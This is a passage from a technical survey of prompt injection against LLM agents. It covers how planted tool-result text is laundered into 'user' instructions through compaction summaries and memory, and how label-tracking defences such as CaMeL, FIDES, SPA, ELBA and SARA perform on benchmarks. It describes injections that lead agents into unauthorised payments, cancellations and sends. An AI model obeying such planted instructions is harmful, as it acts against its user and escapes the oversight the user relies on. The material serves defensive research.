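A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. This works for a user who asks for an answer in Spanish, but many injections don't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. The advice on the Harbour Hotel's page to cancel other reservations doesn't contradict the user's request for a summary, so the rule as written would allow the agent to follow it. A developer can add a standing instruction to ignore all instructions in tool results, but the agent would then ignore the useful ones too.

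After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 88.2% of attacks by human testers, up from 63.8%. It also scored nearly perfectly on an internal test of injections against agents, though that test used a fixed set of attacks. Its science and mathematics scores barely changed. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

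Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are lower still, at 1.0% after fifteen attempts, but the attacks in that benchmark came from an earlier competition. An attacker who specifically targeted Fable 5.1 might succeed more often. A harness that relied only on the model to respect the mark would carry out the tool calls from any successful attack.

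## Experiments on whether origin survives summaries and stored memory

A mark in the prompt can help only while the marked text is still there. Long tasks outgrow the context window, so the harness periodically has a model summarize the conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Many agents also have a memory, a store of short notes that a model writes during one task for use in later ones. In both cases, a model replaces text from several sources with its own. If the rewriting makes untrusted content look as if it came from a trusted source, this is called provenance laundering. Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens and whether labels outside the text prevent it.

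### Compaction in nine coding harnesses

A harness stores each message with a field for its role, such as user or tool. At compaction, it passes these messages to the model that writes the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares two ways that popular open-source coding agents do this. Five harnesses flatten the messages into one string, where a label before each message is the only record of who produced it. They don't alter imitation labels inside a file or web page, so planted text can copy the user's label. The other four pass on a list of messages with the role fields intact.

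He put the same planted text into a tool result for all nine harnesses and ran each harness's own summarising prompt on three models, five times each. A trial counted as laundering if the summary recorded the planted text as the user's own instruction without showing that it came from elsewhere. A language model judged the summaries, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 that it rechecked.

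| Harness | Form in which the summariser gets the messages | Planted text recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 100% (15 of 15 each) |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 93% (14 of 15) |
| Cline | Flattened text | 87% (13 of 15) |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed role fields | 0% (0 of 15 each) |

Like the macOS quarantine attribute, a typed role field is separate from the content it describes, so nothing in a tool result can change it. Flattening is like copying the attribute into the first line of the document and deleting the original, so that anyone who can edit the document can forge the attribute.

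Typed fields didn't remove the planted text, which often appeared in the summaries from Codex and Continue, but described as something a document had contained. The summarising model still had to describe the origin correctly, because a summary has no role field for each sentence. None of the four harnesses failed in its 15 trials, but a harness with a true failure rate of nearly one in five could produce the same result. The 60 trials together are stronger evidence of a low failure rate.

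Further tests with pi suggest that the imitation label causes the laundering. On models from Anthropic and OpenAI, pi laundered 87% of planted text with the label and 6% of the same text without it. Length made no difference in trials from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens, and pi laundered the text in all of them. Repeating the compaction didn't correct the error either. The judge's verdict changed in only two of 36 chains of five successive summaries.

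Warning the summariser reduced laundering but didn't eliminate it. Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule against following injected instructions. Dabirsiaghi tested this rule on flattened text, which Gemini CLI itself doesn't use. Laundering fell from 53% to 46% on Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% on OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% on Zhipu's. A summariser can follow this rule and still record a forged message as something the user wanted.

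The simplest fix is to alter any imitation labels in tool results before flattening, which should reduce laundering to the level of unlabelled text. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check on the finished summary, in which the harness compares each statement attributed to the user with the user's real messages and the untrusted text. If a statement resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the harness relabels it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of laundered statements and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% and wrongly relabelled 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words wrongly relabelled at least 72% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

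The 2% figure comes from only four clean conversations, and Dabirsiaghi wrote all the attacks before the check existed. He expects text that imitates the user's phrasing to evade it. The conversations in the wider study were synthetic, and apart from a few runs of pi, he tested the harnesses' prompts and message formats outside the finished products. He works for Pixee, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such flaws.

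### When the summary takes the user's place

Typed fields protect the summariser's input, but the harness also has to choose a role for its output. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, are coded to do the same. So even a harness that scored 0% in Dabirsiaghi's test can give the user's label to a whole summary, including the parts that came from web pages. Under the conservative merge rule, one untrusted page would make the whole summary untrusted.

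The role matters when other software relies on it. Progent is a security layer that reads the user's request, determines which tool calls it justifies and blocks the rest. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases when the policy was fixed at the first request, compared with 41 when it was rewritten. They then ran simulated banking tasks in which the agent read a planted payment instruction. After compaction, the user only asked the agent to continue, and Progent wrote a policy from whatever text was in the user role.

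| Text that Progent received | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| The request to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary, as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The request to continue, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The summary was identical in the last two rows, so the role alone caused the different results. In a larger run of 100 attacks, 31 succeeded after compaction with Progent in place and 33 with no defence. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, wrote the summaries in these runs.

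Progent's policy named the attacker's account in 7 of 230 cases when the summary included a warning, such as "untrusted" or "suspicious", near the account number, and in 349 of 536 cases when it did not. But the newest summarising models mostly flagged planted instructions, not planted facts. In one test, the user had stated the correct account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different account as a fact. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

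Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of careful reading can fully solve this. Take a system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let P_L be the probability distribution of that text when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the system's chances of allowing the resulting action in each case. Then

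p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The result follows because the system's decision depends only on the text, so it can treat the two cases differently only as far as the text differs. If an attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forged records exactly as often as genuine ones. A better model or prompt can't change this, but an out-of-band label can, because it adds information that the text doesn't contain.

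In their solution, the agent continues from the summary, while Progent, which writes the policy, receives only the user's own messages, word for word. The harness attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival. After compaction, it checks that the messages are unaltered, complete and in order, and if any check fails, the policy permits nothing. When the team reran 40 attacked tasks with this design, no attacker action succeeded. Eight attacks on the design itself also failed. An attacker who tampers with the messages can still stop the agent from working. The design also can't establish that a value is trustworthy when the user leaves it to a document, as in "pay the amount on the invoice", unless the harness can authenticate the document's source.

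Copying the user's messages also protects against the opposite error, losing genuine instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test suite in which summarisers kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most of them. On a coding benchmark, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as having a model summarise them, and cost less. This suggests that the harm comes from rewriting the text rather than shortening it.

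A summariser can also add content that was not in the original history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send a friend the film titles the friend asked for. The summariser recorded the next step as sending the whole list, and the agent sent every title it had found. No attacker was involved, but after compaction the agent couldn't distinguish the summariser's plan from an established fact. The paper's remedy is to delete summary entries that no earlier source supports. Labels could also help if they included a separate value for the model's own suggestions.

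### Facts that gain authority in memory

A compaction summary normally serves one task, but a memory can influence tasks weeks later. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents remember who told them something. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or decision. In the other, it comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A later task depends on that information, and the agent should act on it only if it came from the user.

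The researchers tested each of seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their origin intact and stored 17.8% with too much authority. About two-thirds of the claims they kept therefore gained authority. A low overall rate of claims stored with too much authority can be misleading, because a model may leave out most claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 5.2%, but kept only 11.2% of the claims. When the researchers made the models keep the claim, the rate across all models rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to record the source lowered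 it to 9.9%.

A second test gave agents a ready-made memory and varied how it recorded the origin.

| Memory given to the agent | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in the text and a correct separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
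| The claim with the least trusted label in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

With the claim alone, agents acted about equally often whether or not they had authority. Describing the source in words helped much less than a separate label. The last row applies the conservative merge rule to whole conversations, which stopped nearly all the useful work along with the unauthorised actions. Even correct labels depended on the agent's model to follow them. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when it had a correct label but no source in the text.

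To label stored memories, Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each one. Ordinary code then turned that message's role into a label. In a complete run from conversation to action, this reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. The labels are more precise than those from a conservative merge, but they depend on the model's choice of message, which an attacker could try to manipulate.

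### The non-amplification rule

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take the decision away from the agent's model. They first measured the problem by having six open models, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, write memory notes. The models were told to write helpful notes but were not told to track sources. In synthetic tests, 86.7% to 100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a past approval. In tests built from AgentDojo, the range was 95.8% to 100%.

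These rates are far higher than Zhan and colleagues' 17.8%, but the models were smaller and older and the tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Laundering didn't always cause immediate harm. With notes written by Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, 99.0% of the AgentDojo cases showed laundering but only 8.3% led to an unauthorised action. The laundered notes would still be in memory for later tasks.

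Xu and colleagues' remedy is the non-amplification rule, under which rewriting may preserve information but may not raise its authority. Suppose a memory m contains a claim q, and the observations o₁, o₂ and so on support that claim. Then

authority(q, m) ≤ min{authority(oᵢ) : oᵢ supports q}

The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim's level can rise only through an event that the platform itself has recorded, such as a user confirming a particular action on a particular target. In information-flow theory, this is called endorsement.

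Xu and colleagues use the same minimum as Biba's low-water mark but apply it to each claim separately. One note can therefore contain a fact from the user and another from a web page without both becoming untrusted. This requires the software to work out which sources support each claim. It follows stored pointers to the sources where they exist. Otherwise it searches the memory's metadata for the account, address or file name in the proposed tool call. If the match is unclear, it uses the least trusted candidate.

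A gate then compares the claim's level with the risk of the action:

| Action | Lowest level that permits it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or navigating to an account | User history |
| Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password | User-confirmed |

The gate reads only the metadata that the platform recorded, so adding the phrase "user-confirmed" to a note does not affect its decision. The researchers also tested the parts separately. When notes described their sources in words but no gate checked them, attacks in the synthetic tests succeeded 96.7% of the time with Qwen2.5 3B and 100% with Llama 3 8B. A gate without reliable provenance stopped the attacks but also blocked every confirmed action. With both parts in place, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, including in 629 malicious cases derived from recorded agent runs, and all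 the confirmed actions in the main tests went ahead.

That perfect score follows largely from the set-up, because every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded confirmation and no malicious one did. It also depends on the metadata being intact. When 20% of the source records were missing, the gate still blocked every attack, but it also blocked 18.6% of legitimate actions. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they mislabelled 10% of risky actions as harmless reading, 11.2% succeeded. The harness therefore has to store the metadata where neither the model nor outside content can alter it, which is stronger protection than macOS gives the quarantine attribute.

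Matching a call's arguments to their sources can also miss what influenced the decision to make the call. In the hotel example, the Harbour's page prompted the cancellation, but the Station Hotel's address came from the user's contacts. If the call had no pointer to the summary, matching would trace it to the contacts instead of the page. The gate would still ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it might allow a less risky action that the page had prompted.

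### Trusted tools that pass on untrusted data

A label can also be wrong when content arrives through a tool that the agent trusts. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied this in a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Each new report changes the probabilities according to its reliability r, a number between 0 and 1. Singh sets r to the lower of two scores, one for the channel the report came through and one for how confident its wording is. Reliability can't depend on wording alone because an attacker controls it, and Singh's software gave confidently worded false reports a score of 0.96.

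When two values compete, a report from a channel with score r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). For a score of 0.2, the multiplier is a quarter, so each additional false report lowers the odds of the attacker's value. In simulations, 50 false reports through such a channel never displaced a value supported by four trusted reports. The false value did replace the trusted one after ten false reports when the memory kept the majority value, and after one when it kept the latest.

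When the false reports passed through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, they received the tool's high score, and the attack succeeded every time. The success rate fell to 0% again when the reports kept their original low score. Xu and colleagues' system likewise gives a trusted tool's output the level of the least trusted data the tool read.

Singh's tests were synthetic, and he assigned the channel scores by hand. He simulated the effect of carrying the original score but didn't build the tracking needed to do it in a working agent. Ranking sources also had a drawback. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, because the memory can't distinguish a correction from an attack through the same channel.

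### Reconstructing flows from the logs

Another approach is to let the agent run and trace the origins of its actions afterwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues built NeuroTaint to do this, along with TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half the scenarios, content from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sink, a tool whose use has consequences. The other half have no such flow, though many of them also use both a source and a sink. The benchmark covers three kinds of flow: content that reaches the sink, perhaps reworded; implicit flow, where content affects only the choice of action; and content that returns from memory in a later session.

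NeuroTaint builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and retrieved, and saves the origin labels between sessions. For each use of a sink, it checks for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. This resembles the removal test from information-flow research, but depends on the model's prediction of the agent's behaviour.

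The main result uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) with recall (the share of real flows that the system reports).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

FIDES is an agent system that attaches labels to data and checks them at tool calls. The baseline is a simpler rule based on FIDES, which reports a flow when it finds a known path from a source tool to a sink tool. The baseline doesn't carry labels from one session to the next, and it found only 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes storing the label with each memory entry, notes that FIDES also discards its labels at the end of each run. The baseline reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses.

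A label on the whole context would have caught some of the other misses. The baseline missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows. With a whole-context label, every call after the agent read an untrusted page would have been untrusted too. The label would also have flagged many of the harmless scenarios, but on this benchmark even flagging all 400 scenarios would give an F1 score of 0.667, higher than the baseline's. The comparison therefore shows that NeuroTaint traces flows more precisely than a simple path rule, but it doesn't show that NeuroTaint would protect an agent better than conservative labels.

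NeuroTaint's errors show how hard it is to infer origin from text. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output covered the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't come from it. It also missed 7 of 42 flows in which the agent had reworded the content several times. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547, partly because that model refused some attacks before they reached a sink, which left no flow to detect.

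An audit takes about a quarter of a second on average. NeuroTaint performs it after the run has finished, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the agent from sending an email. It can help an investigator find the page that led to the email, as the macOS provenance attribute helps find the app that wrote a file.

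## Test systems that carry labels outside the model and check them at tool calls

A check can stop a harmful email only if it runs before the agent sends the email and the labels are ready by then. Several research systems do this by keeping the labels in ordinary code, where neither the model nor the text it reads can change them. Most of these systems build on an earlier design that had no labels.

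### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, wanted an assistant that could read email safely. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed building one from two language models and a controller, which is an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The isolated model, which Willison calls the quarantined LLM, reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes data around.

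Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and sends the request to the isolated model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

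An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the isolated model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it on. For free text, the model with the tools always sees only a variable name, because the text could contain the injection.

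Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A manipulated summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another flaw in 2025. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The isolated model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. The controller can't prevent this because it has no record of where the address came from.

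### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to add that record. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool runs, so it has read nothing but the request. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting, the program would look roughly like this:

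```
message := last_email()
address := isolated_model("Find Bob's address", message, type = email address)
send_email(to = address, subject = "Meeting tomorrow")
```

An interpreter outside both models then runs the program line by line. It gives every value a record of where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls this record a capability. A value computed from other values inherits their records. In this program, `message` comes from an outside sender, so the record for `address` lists that sender too.

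Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the policy for that tool. The policy might always allow reading email but allow sending it only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on a list the user trusts, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

An email can't add or reorder steps in the plan, because the plan was finished before the email was opened. It can still influence the values the plan uses, so CaMeL checks the arguments of each tool call. The design also helps privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives only the user's request, while a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the private data.

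The protection depends on the policies. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express finer distinctions than a simple comparison of labels, but someone has to write each tool's policy correctly. Willison doubts that users can do this, since he finds such policies hard after two decades in application security. He also expects people who get many approval requests to start approving all of them.

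CaMeL doesn't check whether the isolated model's output is true. If a policy allows untrusted text in the body of an email, an injection can put a false statement there and the email will still go to the right person. The tracking also has the gaps that Garby and colleagues found, including the untracked retry loop.

### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

Most of these systems use the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, Slack messaging, a travel service and a bank. To test security, AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return and pairs each attack with each user task in the same setting. It then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

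*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds during the task. The completion rates in this table are for runs without attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
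|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 40.9% | 15.8% | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 71.7% | 33.3% | 0.28% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 65.0% | 25.3% | 16.1% | 0.12% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 49.4% | 30.9% | 0.21% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but its task completion rate was 16 to 40 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. The loss was larger on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo with both models, as one would expect of a system that has to plan before it has read anything. During attacks, however, CaMeL can complete more tasks than the undefended agent. On AgentDojo with Gemini, it completed 77.9% of them, compared with 57.4% for the undefended agent.

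Both of those models are small and dated. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports results for CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the 21 Slack tasks. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. The newer models could evidently write workable plans, but the policies blocked most of them.

None of the 105 Slack attacks succeeded against any of the four models, even without policies. AgentDojo's standard attacks are therefore too weak to show how much a gate adds to a current model.

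### FIDES and the label on the conversation

CaMeL's planning model never reads what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planning model read tool results as long as doing so doesn't lower the model's trust level. FIDES works inside the ordinary agent loop, with the model choosing one call at a time.

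FIDES keeps a label for the whole conversation so far, which records whether the content is trusted and who may read it. Each tool result also arrives with labels, and its fields can have different ones. For example, an email's date might be trusted while its subject and body are not.

Adding an untrusted field to the conversation would make the whole conversation untrusted under the conservative merge rule. FIDES therefore compares the labels first, and if the field is less trusted than the conversation, it stores the field in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted fields stay visible, so the model has more information to plan with than in Willison's design.

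The model can pass a hidden variable to a tool unread, query an isolated model about its contents, or open it. Opening it puts the text into the conversation, which is then untrusted for the rest of the task.

Ordinary code checks every proposed tool call against a policy, which can require trusted labels, permitted recipients or both. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For a message, it might require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow the text to come from a web search.

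Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The agent can have the isolated model check for a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. The agent reads only that answer. If it is yes, the agent has the isolated model extract the date and names into another hidden variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

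To support this, FIDES adds a type to each label, ordered by how much information the type can hold:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text from it. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, but it can still trigger an action, so whoever writes the policy has to judge which decisions an outsider may safely influence.

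Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an attack that names the agent's tools. The table shows the number of successful attacks after the researchers checked them by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
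| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Labels and policies stopped every attack even without hidden variables, but the agent then failed most of the banking and Slack tasks. Adding hidden variables recovered part of the loss. With policies on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and about 16 points more with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Travel tasks were the exception with GPT-4o, because the policies already allowed many travel tools in untrusted conversations and the model often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

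Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and an injection attack relies on the same behavior. Once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks the payment.

The labels in this test were probably better than a real harness could produce. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so they would have to mark more fields as untrusted, which would block more tasks.

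### What the FIDES guarantee leaves out

The zeros in the table mean that no attack broke a policy. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on. Costa and colleagues examined such disagreements across all the systems they tested and found three causes. AgentDojo had counted some calls that the policy had blocked. It had also counted calls that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing private. The rest were attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

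That last group shows a limit of the design. An email can instruct the isolated model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it, because the user chose the tool and the recipient. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of an outside email. FIDES also treats answers to the user as harmless, so it would repeat the false price on Saxton's council page.

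The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, means that for any fixed sequence of steps, secret data can't affect what an outsider sees. But the choice of steps may depend on the secret, so someone who can watch the tool calls may learn a little about the secret. Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

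Hiding text can also lead the model to act on too little information. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The subject line of the suspicious transaction was in a hidden variable. GPT-4o never opened the variable, flagged the transaction based only on its large amount, and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and FIDES did not block the change because the conversation had stayed trusted.

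### Labels that last from one request to the next

Unlike FIDES, Girrens and Wang's SPA keeps its labels after a task ends and checks the whole plan before any tool runs. SPA calls its planning model once per request, and the model writes the plan in a small language with only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking the isolated model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. The language has no arithmetic or general-purpose code, so a checker can trace every value through the plan.

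For a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the checker computes

label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The term pc is the label of the conditions that led to the step, like the label on Fenton's program counter. SPA makes the model write down its possible choices in advance, so the checker can examine both branches of each condition, as Denning's compiler did.

SPA divides each stored result into a value, a label and a description. When the user makes another request the next day, the planning model receives only the description, which gives the result's format and what it represents. The planning model wrote that description before any tool ran, so an attacker's text never enters it.

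In the invoice example, SPA would reject Tuesday's plan if the payment tool required trusted input, even if the invoice were genuine.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also created a second benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ, by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, label checks off | Tasks completed, label checks on | Attacks succeeding, checks off | Attacks succeeding, checks on |
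|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance stopped almost every attack without any label checks, so the checks could prevent few more. They still reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, mostly because SPA rejected plans that passed a tool's output to a tool requiring trusted input. The 0.2% in the last row includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

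The test also provides little evidence about attacks that wait in storage. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read the stored values directly, which SPA is designed to prevent, the attack rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They acknowledge that their attack was a poor test of delayed injections. The storage itself worked well. With label checks on, SPA retrieved about 90% of the saved results that later requests needed.

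### Rules built into a programming language

*Language-Based Agent Control* addresses the loss of flexibility differently. Its system, ELBA, has the agent write programs in Haskell, a language whose types describe a program's possible effects as well as its data. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it would write a file or use the network in a way the developer hasn't allowed. The model then tries again after a rejection.

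A type can also serve as an origin tag. In one test, ELBA had to compile bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Entries fetched from DBLP had a type that the agent's own code couldn't create, and the function for writing to the file accepted only that type. In 100 tasks, ELBA got none of 925 citations wrong, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, so it could invent details.

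The type checker can't check everything before a program runs, because the harness may not know until then which website the program will read. For these cases, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels during the run. The type checker prevents the agent's code from bypassing LIO. The harness is written in the same language, so its retry loop is subject to the same rules, unlike CaMeL's.

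ELBA doesn't need a complete plan at the start. An agent's program can call a second agent to read a web page and decide what to do next. The second agent becomes less trusted as it reads, but it keeps any tools its label still permits, unlike Willison's isolated model, which has no tools. The second agent returns its result sealed inside a label. The first agent can pass this result on without reading it, and so stays trusted.

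ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on and 14 to 18 with them off. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with policies on.

Since the standard attacks no longer worked, the researchers simulated attacks that always succeeded. Whenever an agent received text containing an injection, ELBA replaced the agent's instructions with the attacker's text. They did 735 such runs with each model.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, policies off | Attacks succeeding, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
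|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

This result is better evidence for a gate than a low attack rate on the standard benchmark, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. But it covers only the five attack goals in the Slack setting, and a policy can't stop attacks that use only actions it allows.

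### Separating a suggestion from permission

A single untrusted label does not distinguish useful facts from hostile instructions. For example, if a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result. That result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to a stranger. The identifier and the instruction have the same origin, but the agent needs only the identifier to do what the user asked.

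*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, a system that first turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, recipients and fixed values. When a tool result arrives, a language model that isn't given the user's goal checks whether the text proposes an action. If it does, SARA records the proposed tool and arguments. From then on, SARA reviews every call that has outside effects, though it doesn't treat the proposal itself as an attack.

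The review checks three conditions. The action must be within what the user permitted. Anything the call depends on must come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Each argument must have support from the user's request, those earlier results or a harmless default.

SARA also has a rule against provenance laundering. If the stranger's address first appeared in a proposed action, finding it again in a later tool result doesn't make it acceptable. Only the user's request can do that. Without this rule, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.06% to 0.65%. When the researchers instead removed SARA's ability to block a call over an unsupported argument, the rate rose to 2.49%.

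SARA completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL when there were no attacks, finishing 66.7% with GPT-4o mini and 81.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Attacks on SARA succeeded 0.06% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 0.62% with Gemini, so CaMeL was safer with Gemini. SARA offers no formal guarantee, because it relies on language models for its main judgements and some of those models read the attacker's text. The attacks in this comparison followed four standard templates, and an attacker who studied SARA might find wording that its models misjudge.

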